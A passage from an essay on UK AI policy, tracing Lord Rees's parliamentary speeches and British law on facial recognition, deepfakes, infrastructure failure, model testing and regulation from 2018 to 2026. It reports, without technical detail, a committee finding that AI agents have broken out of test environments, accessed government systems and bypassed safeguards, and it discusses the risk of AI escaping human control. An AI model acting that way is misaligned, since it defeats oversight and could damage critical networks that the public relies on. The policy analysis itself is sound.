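British law does little about this. Data protection law exempts purely personal activity, so it may well not cover a curious passenger. The company that runs the search engine is a more obvious target, but it is often abroad. In 2022 the ICO fined Clearview AI £7.5 million and ordered it to delete the data of UK residents. Clearview, an American company, had copied billions of photographs from the internet to build a face search service for police forces and other agencies. A tribunal overturned the decision in 2023 because Clearview's customers were foreign law enforcement and security bodies. In October 2025 a higher tribunal ruled that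 the ICO did have jurisdiction and sent the case back.

The promised facial recognition law may not help much either. In *Two cameras, two rules*, Page criticised the government's consultation for concentrating on law enforcement and argued that police and private users should face consistent standards. Ministers have since promised a separate legal code for businesses, but it is for shops and others that use the technology to tackle crime, not for someone who looks up a fellow passenger out of curiosity.

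### Deepfakes and imitation

Fake video became convincing enough to cost people money within about five years of the speech. In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, paid roughly £20 million after a video call in which the other participants, including the chief financial officer, were fakes. Chatbots can now easily write emails in someone else's style.

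Parliament has dealt mainly with sexual images. Since January 2024 it has been an offence in England and Wales to share an intimate image of someone without their consent, including a deepfake (a realistic fake made with AI). The Act that loosened the rules on automated decisions also made it an offence to create such a fake of an adult, or to ask someone else to. Baroness Owen, a Conservative peer, had campaigned for this and argued that the offence should depend on consent, whatever the maker's motive. Ministers at first wanted prosecutors to have to prove a motive, but later gave way. They brought the offence into force in February 2026, after users of Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, produced large numbers of sexualised pictures of real women.

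Other fakes are illegal only if they fit a broader offence. The Arup trick would be fraud under the Fraud Act 2006, and since 2024 it has been a crime to send a knowingly false message intended to cause non-trivial psychological or physical harm. A convincing video of a person saying something they never said generally breaks no criminal law if it was made without intent to defraud or cause such harm. This is closer to what Rees described, because he worried that people would stop believing genuine video, which prosecution can do little to prevent.

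## July 2023 and after: network failure, testing and regulation

In the debate of 24 July 2023, eight months after the release of ChatGPT, Rees talked about what AI might do to whole societies, whereas in 2018 he had talked mostly about what it might do to individuals. He noted that "excited headlines" had quoted experts on human extinction. According to Hansard, he said this "may be scaremongering", but that the misuse or malfunction of AI was potentially a threat "on the scale of a pandemic".

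Rees was less worried about a takeover by superintelligence than about people coming to depend on interconnected networks. He said a failure that disrupted the electricity grid, GPS or the internet could cause "societal breakdowns that cascade globally".

He said little about the mechanism, but the start of his speech suggests one. AI copes better than humans with fast-changing networks such as traffic and electric grids, he said, so operators have a good reason to hand those networks over to it. After a few years, fewer of their staff would know how to run a grid by hand, and a single bug in widely used software could hit many networks at once. This resembles his 2017 argument about airline pilots, though he did not make the connection. Lord Clement-Jones called overdependence on AI "a rather new but very clearly present risk" in Parallel Parliament's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Debate*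 (2023).

Rees had already warned in his book *On the Future* (2018) that breakdowns could spread through power grids, air traffic control and international finance. He then sat on the Lords committee on risk assessment and risk planning, which published *Preparing for Extreme Risks* in December 2021. The committee criticised the government for assessing emergencies too much in isolation, when one failure can set off others.

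Rees was worried about networks first and added AI later. A solar storm or a fire can black out a region without any software fault, and the usual protections are spare capacity, manual controls and practice at using them. Testing algorithms, which Rees asked for, would prevent only some network failures.

### Lord Fairfax and Baroness Stowell

Two Conservatives had taken opposite sides of this question earlier in the debate. Lord Fairfax of Cameron used his five minutes to speak about human extinction. He argued that twenty years of work had produced no agreed way to control a machine more intelligent than its makers, and that leading researchers thought such machines possible within five to twenty years. He also quoted an OpenAI researcher who saw an even chance that by 2025 AI would be able to design, write and distribute all but the most complex apps by itself. That forecast proved fairly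 accurate. Fairfax asked whether anyone would board an aeroplane if its engineers gave it a 5% chance of crashing.

Baroness Stowell of Beeston, who chaired the Lords Communications and Digital Committee, said "scaremongering about the future" must not distract from present risks and opportunities. She said it suited "the big tech bros" that so few people understood what was going on. Her committee was about to study how language models would develop over three years, and in its report of February 2024 it called apocalyptic fears exaggerated. Three years was a sensible period for planning regulation, but a study of that period could not resolve much about a danger that Fairfax placed five to twenty years away.

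Rees agreed with Stowell about takeover but was closer to Fairfax on how badly things could go wrong. He never said whether he ranked the two dangers by likelihood or by harm, which weakens his position. Network collapse may well be more likely, but unlike extinction, it leaves survivors who can rebuild, so even a small chance of extinction could deserve more attention. Lord Ravensdale had made roughly this case when he opened the debate, by comparing AI with the worst outcomes of climate change.

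Fairfax has not softened his position. In a later debate that he secured, republished by Westminster Brief, he feared that only about five years might be left to protect humanity from superintelligence.

### Superintelligence from 2018 to 2026

In November 2018 Rees had given a reason for doubt. Computers learn quickly when they can practise millions of times and find out at once whether they succeeded, as in a board game. To learn how humans behave, he said, a machine would have to watch real people in homes and workplaces, and it would be "sensorily deprived by the slowness of real life". He said that perhaps nobody would ever overcome this barrier, but that if somebody did, machines would think and react far faster than people and could have advantages over them.

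Rees described two opposing views of such projections and did not choose between them. DeepMind's staff had become more bullish after beating their own timetable, while Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who created the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thought the projections would remain science fiction for a long time.

Language models got around the barrier by learning a great deal about human behaviour from existing text, so they did not have to observe people at home. The slowness of real life still matters for robots, which have to handle objects, and Brooks's doubts have held up better there. Progress in reasoning and programming has favoured DeepMind's view.

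By July 2023 Rees no longer mentioned the barrier. He said it was still unclear whether robots would be "idiot savants" or show wide-ranging superhuman intelligence, and whether we should worry more about breakdowns and bugs or about being outsmarted. His position in June 2026 was almost the same. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI, had spoken of human extinction, and Rees said this "may be an exaggeration". He again put network failure first and called it the biggest scare of the coming decades.

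The government has gone further than Rees in warning about AI that builds itself. In 2016 Rees attributed the idea of an intelligence explosion to "AI evangelists". In November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned of systems that "could build themselves without human control" and called this a dangerous tipping point (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Burnham said he reached this view after talking to the heads of AI companies and to the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. The institute has much less reason to exaggerate than the companies, which have an interest in being thought powerful.

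### Outages and AI incidents

Several large failures since 2023 look like small versions of what Rees described:

- In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting doctors' surgeries.
- In March 2025 a fire at one electrical substation closed Heathrow for most of a day.
- In April 2025 Spain and Portugal lost power when generators disconnected one after another. Trains stopped and many mobile phones lost their signal.
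- In October 2025 a fault in Amazon's cloud computing service interrupted banks, apps and the UK tax authority's website.

These failures spread from one system to others, as he expected, but they lasted hours or days and society did not break down. Nobody has shown that AI caused any of them. The Amazon case comes closest to his argument about dependence, because the fault was in automated software that managed internet addresses, though that software was not AI.

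Sabotage did longer damage when a cyberattack stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover for about five weeks in 2025 and affected thousands of its suppliers and other businesses. In 2023 Rees had spoken only of "failure" as the trigger for a collapse. In 2026 he said "breakdowns or sabotage", a good amendment because the evidence on AI is much stronger for attacks than for accidental breakdowns.

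Burnham said the speed and nature of a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions suggested that AI tools had enabled it, though investigations were continuing. The NCSC, the government's cyber security agency, expects AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years (*Cyber chief*). Constantin (2026) reports in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* that the AI Security Institute found two OpenAI tools could break its hardest hacking test in five hours.

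Defenders have the same tools. The AI minister, Narayan (2026), told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* that AI had helped to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities across 18 departments in two government pilots. It is hard to say which side gains more. An attacker needs only one vulnerability, while a defender has to find many and get each one fixed, often on old equipment.

Rees's ranking has so far held up as a guide to what goes wrong most often, but less well as a way of dividing the risks. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, says that AI agents have broken out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards. An agent that did this inside a power company could cause the network failure Rees feared, through the loss of control he thought less pressing. The absence of a machine takeover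 so far is also weak evidence that one could not happen, because the systems people worry about most do not exist yet.

### Testing algorithms like drugs

Rees's one fairly definite request in 2023 was that "innovative algorithms" be thoroughly tested before wide deployment, as drugs are before a government approves them. A drug's maker has to run trials, show the results to a regulator and wait for a licence, which the regulator can refuse.

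Britain already does something like this for some AI products whose purpose the regulator knows. Lord Kakkar said in the same debate that the medicines regulator treats medical AI much like medical devices, with safety and performance checks that depend on the risk. Driverless vehicles will need authorisation under the Automated Vehicles Act.

A general-purpose model is harder to test in this way. A drug has a fixed composition and a stated use, whereas the same model may write poems and control a company's computers, and its maker may update it a week later. It is also unclear which algorithms would need approval. The House of Lords Library (2023) had told members before the debate that AI has no single agreed definition. Testing every new algorithm would overwhelm any regulator, so a workable testing requirement would probably cover only the most capable models and the uses where mistakes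 are dangerous.

### What governments did, 2023–2026

The Conservative government published its White Paper on AI regulation in March 2023, four months before Rees spoke. The White Paper gave existing regulators five principles to apply, including safety and the right to contest decisions, and created no new legal duties. Lord Ravensdale suggested giving the principles legal force.

Replying to the debate, Viscount Camrose called the White Paper a first step and said ministers were "unafraid to take further steps if needed". He named Rees twice, once on jobs and once on the "multinational conglomerates" that Rees feared could evade regulation by moving between countries. He replied that ministers had met these companies. He did not respond to the comparison with drugs or to the warning about networks. He promised £100 million for a taskforce on advanced models, whose chair would report directly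 to the prime minister, and a global summit that autumn.

At the summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. Leading companies agreed to let governments test their models before release. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which the government renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025. This was real progress towards Rees's request within four months of his July speech, although ministers had planned the summit and the taskforce before he spoke.

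None of it was compulsory, and the King's Speech that month contained no general AI bill. In the debate on the speech, Holmes said he had to concentrate more on the technology missing from it than on what was there. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised not to release a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set themselves.

Labour won the July 2024 election on a manifesto that promised binding regulation of the few companies making the most powerful models. In its first King's Speech, the government said more vaguely that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". In November 2025 a minister could not confirm the timing of any bill, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025). The King's Speech of May 2026 left out the AI bill and instead announced a "regulating for growth" bill, which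 would let businesses try new products under relaxed rules.

Rees spoke about three weeks later, on 4 June 2026. The minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, said that most AI should be regulated "at the point of use" by each industry's existing regulators, and that ministers had asked 19 regulators for plans. She said the AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 models, and that Anthropic and OpenAI had strengthened their safeguards as a result. She touched on Rees's subject when answering another peer about the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which requires essential services to manage risks from any cause.

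Lord Harper, a Conservative, asked her why the government had dropped its promise. According to Hansard, she replied that AI has many uses and that regulators know their own sectors. Both points were just as true in 2024, when Labour made the promise, so they do not explain the change. Regulating AI at the point of use also does little about a model that is dangerous before anyone uses it. Lord Watson of Invergowrie gave the example of Claude Mythos. Anthropic had declined to release it to the public because of its dangerous capabilities, but a less careful company might have released it.

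In the same debate, Lord Tarassenko pointed out that ministers could close the institute overnight, because it is only a unit within a government department. He had drafted a bill to make it an independent body with its own legal basis. Lord Young of Acton disagreed. He argued that Anthropic's decision to send Mythos to the institute showed that companies already have a commercial reason to be careful, and that more rules would favour big firms with compliance departments. His argument may hold for companies that sell to banks and governments, but it is less reassuring about a company that gives its models away.

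### The position under Andy Burnham

Burnham, who became prime minister in the summer of 2026, has changed the tone on AI considerably but has so far barely changed the law. He has set up an AI Cabinet committee, which he will chair, and the Budget provided another £500 million for testing advanced AI and for cyber defences. In October, Narayan told companies in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that they should not release a system if they could not control its risks, which sixteen of them had already promised in Seoul.

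The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill matters most for Rees's main worry, but it had still not passed at the end of November. It covers health, energy and water, adds data centres, and requires organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Ministers are also considering how it could deal with AI that escapes human control. The bill does not yet cover government services, and the government has promised only to review whether it should, even after the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions.

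Ministers have also used the bill to seek wider powers. Martin (2026) reported in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* that amendments published in August would let them order companies in critical sectors to stop buying from a supplier or to disable its equipment. Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that ministers were also exploring ways to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threaten national security.

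A further clause followed in October. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) reads it as a power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and make them test their models, if an energy company or data centre relies on those models. That would be a substantial part of what Rees asked for, although the power would depend on who used a model, not on whether the model was ready for release. Smith opposes the clause and may be reading it as broadly as possible.

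The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, said on 6 December that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty. So for now, the UK cannot require a company to have a general-purpose model tested before release, and cannot block the release because the model is unsafe.

| Step in approving a drug | Nearest equivalent for advanced AI in the UK, December 2026 |
|---|---|
| The maker must run tests | No general duty |
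| A regulator examines the evidence | The AI Security Institute tests models that companies agree to share |
| The maker needs a licence to sell | No licence |
| The regulator can withdraw the product | No general power on safety grounds |

Some existing laws could still keep a particular service out of Britain for other reasons. For example, the communications regulator, Ofcom, can ask a court to block a website that breaks the Online Safety Act. But the committee of MPs listed ten gaps in the UK's arrangements, including the lack of a power to halt deployment and of any legal right to see a model. A peer had already complained in July that there was no legal right to see a model, and a minister replied, according to Hansard, that the government would legislate "where we need to".

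Reynolds objected that Britain might lose access to the best models if it passed a law. Constantin reports that officials also fear a new regulator could end the institute's early access to American models. Rees had a similar worry about conglomerates that can choose their jurisdiction, but he drew the opposite conclusion, that rules needed to apply globally.

Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. The EU's figure is only four percentage points higher, although it has a binding AI law and the UK does not, and other European rules may account for part of the difference. A duty to wait for government approval would probably cause longer delays than the EU's law does. Still, these figures are not evidence that companies would abandon a market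 of nearly 70 million people over a requirement to test. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, says Parliament can set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

### Rules with global range

In 2023 Rees asked how the UK could help to set up "an enforceable regulatory system with global range". No such system exists, but the EU's AI Act comes nearest because it applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Makers of the most powerful models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, though they do not need a licence before release. The Act does not apply in Great Britain, but British users may benefit when a company makes one version of a model for everyone.

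The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which the UK signed in September 2024, is a binding treaty for countries that ratify it. It covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and contains no system for approving new models. The Bletchley declaration is not binding, and neither is most of the other work that a minister listed in June 2026, in Hansard's record of a question on global governance: the summits, the G7, discussions at the United Nations and partnerships between national institutes.

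Burnham wants to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to agree a "Manchester Compact". Under two of its proposed guardrails, developers would report incidents quickly and independent experts could check how they manage risks. The government puts this agreement ahead of a domestic AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). That order is reasonable if agreement comes soon. But Lord Browne asked in the 2023 debate how Britain could shape international law while its own was "still largely hypothetical", and his question still applies three years later.

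Rees had become more doubtful about enforcement by June 2026. He said "the Atomic Energy Authority", presumably meaning the International Atomic Energy Agency, works because nobody can build an atom bomb without large and conspicuous facilities, but that developers of "rogue viruses" and cyber criminals are much harder to control. He was comparing bombs with sabotage, not with AI in general. Training the most advanced AI models takes enormous data centres, which inspectors could find about as easily as a uranium plant. Once a company publishes a model for anyone to download, criminals can run it on far less equipment, and inspectors have little to look for. An inspection agency of the kind Rees had in mind could therefore be useful for AI, but mainly before a model is released.
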